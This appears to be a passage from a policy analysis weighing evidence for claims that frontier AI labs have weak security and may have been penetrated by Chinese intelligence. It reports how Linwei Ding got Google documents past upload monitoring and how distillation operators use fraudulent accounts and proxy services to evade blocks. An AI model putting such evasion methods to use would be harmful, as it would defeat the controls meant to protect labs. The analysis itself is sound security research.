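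The memo is the best evidence that he meant what he said. He wrote it before he had a fund, for people who were more able to punish him for it than to reward him. He received a formal warning for it and, if his account is right, it contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his first shares were due. He says it still offered him equity worth close to a million dollars, but he refused to sign the agreement that came with it. Some former colleagues told Goldman they suspected he had been preparing the essays and the fund while still at OpenAI. Even if that is true, he had little to gain financially from annoying his managers with a confidential memo.

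Even if he is sincere, Aschenbrenner may have been careless with secrets himself. Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party he had told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two said they had overheard it themselves. Aschenbrenner and Wang deny it through spokespeople, and Goldman says the allegation had nothing to do with Aschenbrenner's dismissal. If the allegation is true, it embarrasses him but also supports his complaint that lab employees give away secrets at parties.

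Goldman's sources disagree more about him than about his ideas. A researcher still at OpenAI was alarmed by how readily he annoyed his superiors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked there at the same time, admired his instinct to act. An expert on AI governance said the essays put into words "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". If that includes his view of security, many insiders shared it, but that doesn't mean each of them had checked it.

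### Andreessen's assumption

Andreessen's statement, which Aschenbrenner quotes at length, has a different origin from the rest of the chapter. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) traces it to a public argument with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. Khosla had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen replied by comparing AGI with the atomic bomb. If the comparison held, he argued, labs this easy to steal from were intolerable and the government must nationalise OpenAI at once.

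He later explained that he did not want the government to step in and had meant to show the folly of closed development. He called people like Khosla "AI authoritarians". He made the remark about nightly downloads as part of an argument whose conclusion he rejected. He may well have believed the remark, but he introduced it with the words "My own assumption". He also described how spies could steal the labs' work, by bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, but did not claim that they had done so. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, agreed that a state could easily steal the labs' work.

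Aschenbrenner quoted the caveat too, but the statement shows only that a prominent investor found the idea believable. It adds nothing to Aschenbrenner's own evidence about the labs.

### Coxon's 90 per cent

Jacob Coxon is a more serious witness because he spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the main stage of training a language model. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself. A month later he told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at both. Asked how sure he was, he said "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

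According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026), Coxon said that people inside the labs talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, though he considers it a serious matter. He named no suspects, said he did not want a witch-hunt, and admitted that he was no specialist in security procedures. *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, notes that he offered no evidence and reports that Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. The suspicion falls on a large group, since by one count researchers from China make up 38 per cent of the top AI talent working in the United States.

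Coxon could have reached 90 per cent without seeing anything. Suppose each lab has 1,000 employees with useful access, and three in every thousand secretly work for Chinese intelligence. If each employee's loyalty is independent of the others', the chance that a lab has at least one spy is 95 per cent, and the chance that both labs do is 90 per cent. But if the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is about 10 per cent for one lab and 1 per cent for both. The result depends heavily on a rate that a researcher has no way to observe. A spy may also have no access to the methods or weights that matter.

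Coxon's number also supports his argument that the American labs should slow down. The usual objection is that China would then catch up. He answers that a lead is worth little anyway, because China can hack the labs and copy their advances whenever it likes. Aschenbrenner starts from much the same belief and concludes that the labs must tighten their security so that America can keep its lead. Andreessen used the belief to argue against secrecy.

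Agreement among people with such different aims is weaker evidence than usual here, because they may all have picked up the claim from the same discussions. *Situational Awareness* had been circulating among AI researchers for two years when Coxon gave his interview, so his colleagues' jokes about spies may partly echo Aschenbrenner.

Coxon is more useful on hiring. He says that the labs don't check the backgrounds of people working on what could become a superweapon, which matches Aschenbrenner's remark that there was "basically no background-checking". American employers generally need a candidate's permission to commission an outside background check, so an employee should know whether his employer asked for it. The two men's accounts cover both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes them more useful than an account of OpenAI alone. But each man can speak confidently only about his own hiring,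 and a lab may vet people again before giving them access to its most valuable secrets.

### Those who run the labs, and those who cannot speak

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is better placed than any researcher to know whether spies have been caught. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that in March 2025 he assumed foreign agencies had already obtained sensitive information from American AI companies. He thought they were mainly after algorithmic knowledge, sometimes only a few lines of code. He had a reason to sound worried, since he was asking for government help against spying and wanted strict limits on chip exports to China. But a chief executive seldom gains by telling customers that spies have probably stolen from his industry. As Techzine reports it, his claim is still an assumption, and *America's Superintelligence Project*, a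 2025 report, also went no further than calling the labs "likely penetrated".

Many former employees who might have confirmed or contradicted Aschenbrenner had reason to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, said he stood to lose his vested shares unless he signed a promise not to criticise the company. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, which thezvi reprints, asking for the right to warn the public about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter wasn't about espionage, and one signatory, Neel Nanda, said he had nothing in particular to warn about. But it explains why former employees' silence is poor evidence that security was good.

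Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, objected that letting safety staff reveal confidential information whenever they saw fit could be dangerous. His point applies especially to security, where the most convincing testimony would include the details an attacker needs. Outsiders will therefore mostly hear vague testimony, and they need an auditor or an official inquiry to examine the details.

Aschenbrenner's testimony can support the description of startup-grade security at one company, OpenAI, from 2023 until he left in April 2024. It is strongest on access, vetting and managers' priorities, but too patchy to place even OpenAI on RAND's scale, because he could not see the alarms and monitoring. His evidence for the vulnerability claim is limited to theft by insiders. He knew roughly what a disloyal colleague could have read, but not whether anyone would have noticed the colleague taking it.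 Judging how well OpenAI would have resisted hackers working from abroad requires evidence from people who have tried to break in. None of these witnesses reports having seen a spy, so they can offer only suspicions in support of the penetration claim. Aschenbrenner admits he is no expert on the remedy.

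## What did the public record show about lab security in 2024?

In June 2024, outsiders could check Aschenbrenner's description of the labs only against a criminal indictment, a new policy document from Google DeepMind and the companies' own promises. A month later, the New York Times revealed a break-in at OpenAI that the company had kept quiet for more than a year. This evidence covers Google fairly well, OpenAI in part and the other labs hardly at all.

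### The break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. According to a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The newspaper's sources were two people who knew about the incident and spoke anonymously.

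OpenAI's executives told staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also thought the theft did not endanger the country, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state.

The hacker got into OpenAI's internal forum but did not reach its models. Employees are likely to explain a company's methods in plain words on such a forum, though, and Aschenbrenner wanted methods protected first. Outsiders don't know whether the hacker found anything a rival could use.

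If OpenAI's executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, an attacker from RAND's two weakest classes read the technical discussions of a leading AI company. That comes close to Aschenbrenner's harshest charge, that the labs can barely keep out beginners. But the report doesn't explain how the hacker got in, and a gifted individual can do a lot with little money, so this one breach doesn't prove that ordinary amateurs could have done it. If the executives were wrong, the hacker may have worked for a state. The FBI could have compared the hacker's tools and servers with those from other cases, while OpenAI could study only its own case.

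The New York Times linked the break-in to Aschenbrenner's memo, but the dates he and OpenAI give suggest he meant another incident. If those dates are right, OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023 that nobody has publicly described.

By June 2024 there had been at least one theft that neither the thief nor OpenAI had made public. Because of this delay in disclosure, the lack of known thefts could have been mistaken for evidence that the labs were keeping amateurs out.

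### What Google DeepMind admitted

Aschenbrenner writes that Google DeepMind, which may have the best security of any lab, "straight-up admits" to being at level 0 of its own scale. The scale comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a plan for handling future models that could cause severe harm. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the plan on 17 May, a few weeks before the essays appeared. The plan has five levels of protection against the theft of model weights and roughly matches four of them to RAND's.

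| Google DeepMind's level | Main measures | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Industry-standard controls, such as multifactor login, basic access control and tests by hired attackers | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Locked-down storage; models in development kept apart from those in products | SL3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can open raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need | SL3 to SL4 |
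| 3: High-trust developer environments | Anyone who can open raw weights works on a tamper-resistant computer with extra logging | SL4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights at all; special chips shield them even while the model runs | SL5 |

Google does not state in the framework which level it had reached. "Status quo" could mean the industry's normal practice, since the measures listed under it are "industry standard". But level 0 on the framework's second scale, which covers safeguards on models in use, is also called "Status quo", and it consists of safety training and misuse filters that Google's released models already had. Google planned to implement the framework only by early 2025, so Aschenbrenner's reading is the natural one, though "admits" is stronger than the text. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum read it the same way in *DeepMind's Frontier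 Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* and was disappointed, having assumed that Google was already around level 2 or 3.

His description of level 0 as "only the most banal and basic measures" is harder to defend. Level 1 corresponds to SL3, so level 0 covers everything below that, including a solid SL2. Hiring people to attack your own systems is more than many young software firms do.

Aschenbrenner also makes the gap look slightly wider than it was. He writes that a lab would need about level 1.5 to keep out well-resourced criminals. But Google matches its level 1 to RAND's SL3, which RAND designed to stop crime syndicates, so level 1 would be roughly enough. Level 0 falls short either way, as he says.

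One reason Google was not further along is that it expected the severe risks to come from future models and planned to have the protections ready well before then. Aschenbrenner's complaint is stronger against that planned pace than against Google's security at the time, because he thought the hardest protections would take years to build.

The framework doesn't cover algorithmic secrets such as training methods, so Level 0 is evidence only about how Google guarded its weights.

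### Linwei Ding's notes

The indictment that Aschenbrenner cites concerns Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he saved copies of confidential material as PDFs from his laptop's notes app and uploaded them to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. According to The Wire China, by the trial they counted over 1,200 documents totalling more than 14,000 pages.

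Aschenbrenner writes that Ding stole "key AI code". Prosecutors charged him with stealing design specifications for Google's own AI chips, for systems built on chips it bought, and for the software that divides work among thousands of chips. The charges don't mention model weights or training methods, the two assets that worried Aschenbrenner most. The documents could still help someone build a better supercomputer, which is valuable to a country short of advanced chips.

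Google had much more protection than a startup. The indictment lists software that monitored and logged data leaving the network, two-step login, a unique identity for every device, guards, badge readers, and analysts who searched the combined records for signs of trouble. It also lists a check for employees whose badge and laptop appeared to be in different places.

Ding got past these controls with simple tricks. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that the upload monitor relied on clues such as the author's identifier or the internal folder a document came from, and that copying and pasting had removed them. The software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. In December 2023, while Ding was in China seeking investors, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office, and Google failed to notice that his laptop was in another country. According to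 The Wire China, the intern told the court that employees often swiped badges for colleagues after Google began requiring them to come to the office.

Google did catch Ding once, after he uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. The company noticed because some contained information about its employees, which suggested that he might be planning to poach colleagues. An investigator called him six days later. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything confidential, and the investigator closed the case.

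Google's logs already contained evidence of the earlier uploads, but Google checked them only on 29 December, after an outsider reported that Ding had pitched his own startup to investors in Beijing. That was 19 months after his first upload and three days after he resigned, and he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that Ding's recklessness gave him away. An agent working for an intelligence service would probably not have given a public presentation about Google's technology.

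The trial also produced evidence about how far Google restricted access to its secrets internally. According to the indictment, Google let only employees with relevant duties see the stolen secrets. But Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that, according to Ding's lawyers, more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, some of which carried no confidentiality notice. The lawyers had a strong reason to make Google look careless, since the law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Wire China reports that Google's systems refused Ding access to some internal documents in December 2023. Google evidently restricted access to some of its secrets, but perhaps not to most of the ones he took.

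In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, meaning theft intended or known to benefit a foreign government. The conviction is only limited evidence that Google's security was strong. Fisher Phillips' *Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets gets guilty verdict* explains that the law requires only basic protective measures taken in good faith. According to a defence filing summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), the jurors did not find 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven.

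In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The order, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes, concerns the period of the thefts, from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding did not meet a state-owned company or apply to a government talent programme until late 2023.

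On 1 September the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge called the theft systematic and brazen, and the prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

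In June 2024 only the charges were public. The trial has since confirmed that the trick with the notes app worked, but it is unclear how much the theft was worth to anyone. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the secrets to anyone, or even opened the files after uploading them. They argued that the documents would let a company skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, but a defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system from them. Before Ding founded his startup, a Chinese recruiter had told him that Google's systems were so specialised that its engineers might adapt badly elsewhere.

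The case is strong evidence on the narrower question of insider controls. An engineer with no known training in espionage took thousands of pages from Google, which had a large security team, and the company learned of it from someone else. Google's monitoring recorded what he did, but its staff failed to check the right records even after he had aroused suspicion. An intelligence service that recruited someone in Ding's position could have obtained the same documents. The case is not evidence of how well Google guarded its models' weights, which Ding was not accused of accessing.

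### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, limit access to employees whose jobs required it, and run a programme for detecting insider threats. These commitments seem to contradict Aschenbrenner's statement less than a year later that there was "basically no background-checking, silo'ing, controls".

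But his statement is about algorithmic secrets, and the commitments were about weights. A lab could have kept its promise to the White House while letting every researcher read about every new training method. The commitments also set no standard that an outsider could measure. Each company promised to protect its weights from insiders as well as it protected its most valuable intellectual property, so a company that guarded its trade secrets poorly could comply by guarding its weights just as poorly.

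Some companies made more specific promises. By mid-2023 Anthropic had said it was introducing two-party control, which prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Google DeepMind's framework still let some people do so at every level below its highest. The critic added that the number of people who can open the weights matters less than whether they can then email them out. In September 2023 Anthropic also promised that once its models became significantly more dangerous, non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. It did not claim to meet that standard yet.

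OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for stronger security for models that reached a high level of risk. In June 2024 the company published a description of its research systems. It said that access to stored weights needed approval from more than one person and that the research network could connect only to approved internet addresses. Both measures go beyond what one would expect of a typical startup. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists weight security as a feature common to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies.

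These are the companies' own accounts, and several describe plans. Even an accurate list of controls doesn't show that they work, as the Ding case demonstrates. Still, it would have been false to say that Google had "basically no controls" on its model weights, and probably false to say it of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The companies' statements do less to address his complaint about background checks. The indictment lists many of Google's safeguards, including contracts, training and monitoring, but not vetting of new employees, though prosecutors did not have to list everything. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the company needed the best people in the field, which "comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out". Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to reject applicants because of their nationality, but do not forbid checking individual candidates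 for undisclosed ties to a foreign government or company.

The labs may have taken only modest precautions partly because they did not think their models were dangerous to lose. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands. An executive who believes this will base security spending on commercial risk, not national security. Aschenbrenner agreed with her about the models of 2024 but worried about losing the methods.

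Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), published in March, offers the closest thing to an outside view of the young companies. It reports that Google and Microsoft had invested in counter-espionage for years, but that the newer AI companies were in a different position. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, had given talks and advice to smaller companies and found in some cases that "they just haven't thought about it at all". He partly blamed investors' pressure to launch products quickly. He advised AI developers to first list their confidential data and who had access to it, which suggests that some hadn't.

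Carlin named no company, and his remark covers only some of those he dealt with. OpenAI was by then far larger than a typical startup, so he may not have been referring to it. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told Axios that some organisations didn't take the problem seriously, but even those that did were "still being successfully hacked and exploited". If so, a theft alone doesn't show that the victim had startup-grade security.

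### The verdict for mid-2024, firm by firm

Google had monitoring, investigators and restricted areas that few startups could afford. Its own framework suggests that it guarded its weights below SL3, and the Ding case shows that it lacked the reliable protection against insiders that SL3 also requires. SL2 with some stronger elements seems a fair estimate. That would leave Google about three levels short of state-proof security, so Aschenbrenner's alarm was more justified than his comparison to a startup.

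**OpenAI** fits the description best, at least in how it protected its methods. If the company was right about the hacker, a single person got into its technical discussions, and Aschenbrenner's account of loose access is also about OpenAI. But the break-in happened in early 2023, more than a year before he published. The evidence about its weights is more favourable, since the hacker did not reach them and the company later described real controls on access, but that evidence is too thin to support a RAND rating.

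Anthropic had made the strictest promises about protecting model weights, and no break-in there was publicly known. If it had put two-party control into practice by June 2024, its weights were better protected than a startup's. But no trial or leak had shown publicly how well its defences worked, and its promises did not cover methods.

Meta released the designs of its main models, so a thief had little reason to steal those, but might still have wanted its unreleased models and methods. Neither Meta nor xAI was among the three companies that METR credits with a detailed safety policy before the May 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to adopt one. Carlin's remark about young companies under pressure to launch may well have applied to xAI, which was only about a year old, but there is no public evidence either way.

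## Has Chinese intelligence penetrated a frontier lab, as far as anyone can show?

No one has shown publicly that Chinese intelligence has penetrated a frontier lab. By early December 2026, no government or frontier lab had announced that the Chinese state had got into a lab's systems or placed an agent on its staff, and nobody had confirmed that any state had stolen a frontier model's weights. This is limited evidence against penetration, because a competent operation would leave much the same public record.

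### The closest cases

Two well-known leaks of model weights came from outsiders to whom the developer had given access, and neither involved a spy as far as anyone knows. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model.

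The known incidents inside frontier labs don't fit the claim either. OpenAI believed that its 2023 hacker was a private individual, and a judge found too little evidence that Linwei Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government when he copied Google's files. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, the employee arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recorder at OpenAI is a Saudi, whom prosecutors charged under a recording law and not as a foreign agent. Articles like this one also make the public evidence seem stronger than it is. It states that Ding gave Google's material to China, which prosecutors did not prove, and its opening story about a spy who befriends an OpenAI employee at a playground is a scenario from the company's security training.

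OpenAI reported in October 2024 that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had emailed malware to its employees, and that the attempt had failed.

Congress's main report on Chinese AI does not publicly allege a break-in at a lab. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the report on 20 November with the House select committee on China. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that it draws on classified briefings as well as hearings. Its five headline findings concern the spread of Chinese models in the American economy, the capabilities that Chinese firms extract from American models and the risks of using the results. The committees do not allege an intrusion into a lab or a theft of weights in any of the five. But they weren't investigating break-ins, and their report has a classified annex, so the omission proves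 little.

A lab that found an intruder might also struggle to identify who was responsible. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes a lone activist, a loose group of criminals and a state espionage operator who each used AI to attack many victims. The company writes that a year earlier, each of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people. Investigators can therefore no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it. A lab would need other evidence, such as servers or malware known from earlier operations, before it could attribute an attack to the Chinese government.

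### Khanna's letters

The most direct attempt to find out came from Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. In letters dated 30 September 2026, he asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to their model weights. He also asked what they do to prevent such theft. According to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* by Alper, who first reported the letters for Reuters, Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click if it stole an advanced model's weights. Alper noted that few thefts of weights by malicious actors are known.

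Khanna was right to ask about attempts as well as successes. A company that has caught and blocked 40 attempts has some evidence of how well its detection works. A company that reports none may be secure, may not interest attackers, or may be failing to detect them. But Khanna asked about weights, while Aschenbrenner expected the methods to leak first. Khanna also couldn't compel anyone to answer, because he was in the minority party.

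Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy responded immediately to Reuters, and by early December none of the five was known to have published a reply. Companies have reasons to stay quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for stock market listings that Mint expected to value each at more than $1 trillion, and a confirmed theft would hurt the price. But American rules require listed companies to disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, though they may delay if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security.

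### What doesn't amount to a breach

Distillation of Claude and GPT models isn't evidence of a breach, because the distiller only asks the models questions through an account. It does break the companies' terms of use, and often involves false identities.

Phishing, the use of deceptive emails to obtain passwords or install malware, shows that attackers tried to get in, not that they succeeded. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee in a campaign that the security firm Proofpoint linked to China. According to the article, they targeted fewer than ten people, at think tanks and similar bodies outside the labs, and Proofpoint saw an interest in American policy, not in stealing technology.

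A company that recruits a lab's researchers may not be working with an intelligence service, even when a new employee brings secrets along. Mint reports that American companies also accuse each other of taking secrets this way, as when xAI sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI. Recruitment would support the penetration claim only if there were evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed it.

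### How much can one infer from silence?

The lack of confirmed cases should lower estimates of penetration only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Chinese intelligence has penetrated a particular lab, and that a successful operation stays secret 80 per cent of the time. Of 100 such labs, 50 would have been penetrated, 40 of them without being exposed. The other 50 would also have no confirmed case. So 40 of the 90 labs with no confirmed case, or about 44 per cent, would have been penetrated. The lack of a confirmed case therefore lowers the estimate by only about six percentage points.

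The table shows the estimate after silence for other starting beliefs and other rates of secrecy.

| Belief in penetration beforehand | Operations stay secret 95% of the time | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 49% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% | 67% | 44% |

If nearly all operations stay secret, the lack of a known case should barely change people's estimates. Coxon's 90 per cent, for example, would fall to about 88 per cent if four in five operations stay secret.

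The public hears of an operation only if somebody detects it and somebody discloses it. If labs detect 40 per cent of successful operations and the public learns of half of those, 80 per cent stay secret. Both rates are guesses, but OpenAI's silence about the 2023 break-in suggests that the second is well below 100 per cent. The national security experts RAND consulted would probably put the secret share higher for the best-resourced operations. Attackers may also be getting harder to spot. AI companies such as Anthropic catch some hackers by monitoring how their models are used, but *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that China-linked groups now run AI inside their victims' own cloud systems, where outsiders see less of it.

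Some serious operations become public. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several American government systems, including networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denied it. If the suspicion is right, it strengthens the claim that labs are vulnerable, since few companies defend themselves better than those agencies. It is harder to infer from this case whether a breach of a lab would stay secret, because nobody knows how many similar operations remain hidden, and government agencies may be better than companies at detecting intruders.

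The lack of public reports of breaches is stronger evidence against claims that spies have penetrated many labs. Suppose spies had got into five labs and each operation had an independent 80 per cent chance of staying secret. All five would stay secret only about a third of the time, so the lack of reports would lower a 50 per cent estimate that this had happened to about 25 per cent. The actual drop would be smaller, because the operations would not be independent if the same service ran them with the same skills. Still, if spies were downloading from American labs every night, as Andreessen describes, they would have needed a lot of luck or skill to stay hidden this long.

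With better detection, the lack of any publicly known penetration would be stronger evidence that none had happened. Suppose labs kept detailed access records for years and let outside investigators search them, and half of all successful operations became public as a result. Continued silence would then lower a 50 per cent estimate that a lab had been penetrated to 33 per cent. A published statement from an investigator that a specific search had found nothing would be more useful still, provided readers knew what the search could have caught.

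Positive evidence could move the estimate much further. A finding ten times more likely if a lab has been penetrated than if it hasn't would raise a 50 per cent estimate to 91 per cent. Court cases can supply such evidence. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine secrets from GE Aviation, which linked a particular theft attempt to the MSS. The Ding case didn't establish such a link. Leaks from the attacker's side can also help. In 2024, leaked internal files from the Chinese hacking contractor I-Soon revealed some of its targets. Testimony from a defector who could name a source inside a lab, with details the lab could check, would be much stronger evidence than the account of an employee like Coxon, who reported conversations among colleagues.

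Intelligence agencies can also publish their assessments. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* and judged that the distillation was taking place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than that the government directed it. A similar statement that the MSS had obtained a lab's weights or methods would be strong evidence, even if the agencies did not disclose their sources. The lack of such a statement is weak evidence that the MSS has not obtained them, since the agencies might be protecting their sources.

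### Did the methods leak within 12 to 24 months?

Aschenbrenner's window closed in June 2026. Judging his forecast requires knowing which breakthroughs he meant, whether they reached China, and whether they got there through a leak. He didn't name the breakthroughs in advance, but he described looking for a way to keep improving models once human text ran out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fit that description best.

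OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. It had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is adjusted to favor whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI said the results improved with more of this training and with more time to think, but it did not publish the details of its method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. If Redwood Research is right that OpenAI had kept o1 from the public for ten months, the company already had the breakthrough when Aschenbrenner published his essays. Kannegieter quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying around that time that the company's internal models were "not that far ahead" of those the public could use for free. Outsiders evidently could not rely on company statements to learn of such advances.

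The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, along with the model's weights and a paper describing its method. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek first made a version called R1-Zero by training a conventional model with reinforcement learning alone, using automatic checks of the answers and no worked examples of long reasoning. It then made R1's output easier to read and more reliable by adding a small set of such examples and further rounds of training. Academic groups reproduced the basic effect on small models within weeks.

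So a Chinese company had the breakthrough that best fits Aschenbrenner's description less than eight months after his essays appeared, and about five months before the window he forecast opened. DeepSeek was evidently already working on the problem, though this could still count as an early success for his forecast. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning procedure it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. The most valuable thing DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI may have been that the approach works at scale, which OpenAI made public when it launched o1.

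Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be "years ahead" if they kept their secrets. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to eight months behind closed ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. Lohn's half a year is in the same range.

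All of these compare published models, and the gap between unreleased ones may be wider. Test scores may also overstate how close the followers are. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But even double a seven-month gap would be well short of the two to four years underlying the tenfold and hundredfold estimates.

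Aschenbrenner could answer that the gap is short because the labs didn't keep their secrets, but he could say that whatever route the knowledge took, including routes that lab security can't close. His forecast that China would soon have the key methods has held up fairly well, but his explanation, that they would leak or be stolen, remains unconfirmed. His estimate of the lead that secrecy would have preserved now looks too high, unless theft accounts for most of the difference between that estimate and the actual gap.

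### Five ways to stay a few months behind

Theft is one of at least five explanations for the gap, and they can all be true at once.

| Route | Public evidence that Chinese labs have used it | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by spies or hackers | None confirmed at a frontier lab | A Chinese lab uses a secret method before its inventor has released anything based on it |
| Distillation | Detailed accusations from three US agencies, OpenAI and Anthropic | Chinese progress slows after American labs block the accounts |
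| Open publication | Chinese labs build on the field's published papers and models | Their methods match what is in print and lack unpublished refinements |
| Staff movement | Chinese firms recruit researchers from abroad | A method appears soon after someone who knew it arrives |
| Independent research | DeepSeek published GRPO before o1 appeared | Dated experiments, including failures, lead up to the result |

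Distillation is the best documented of these and by far the largest operation described in detail. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling its models since February 2026. Operators tied to Alibaba ran the largest campaign and used answers from Claude Opus to train Alibaba's Qwen models. The campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of more than 800 per account. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' questions to Claude and returning its answers as their own. One of the distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, Anthropic's most capable kind.

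The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They described a grey market of proxy services, called transfer stations, that hide where requests come from, and software that switches routes when a lab blocks one. In the cases they describe, the firms also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, by mid-2026, Z.AI had collected billions of tokens (word fragments) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for this purpose. The agencies also tied DeepSeek's distillation to both R1 and V3, the conventional model on which DeepSeek built R1.

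If so, R1 was not an entirely independent success. DeepSeek may have published an original training method and still relied on American models for some of the training material. The agencies dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, so it was not the model's full cost even apart from distillation.

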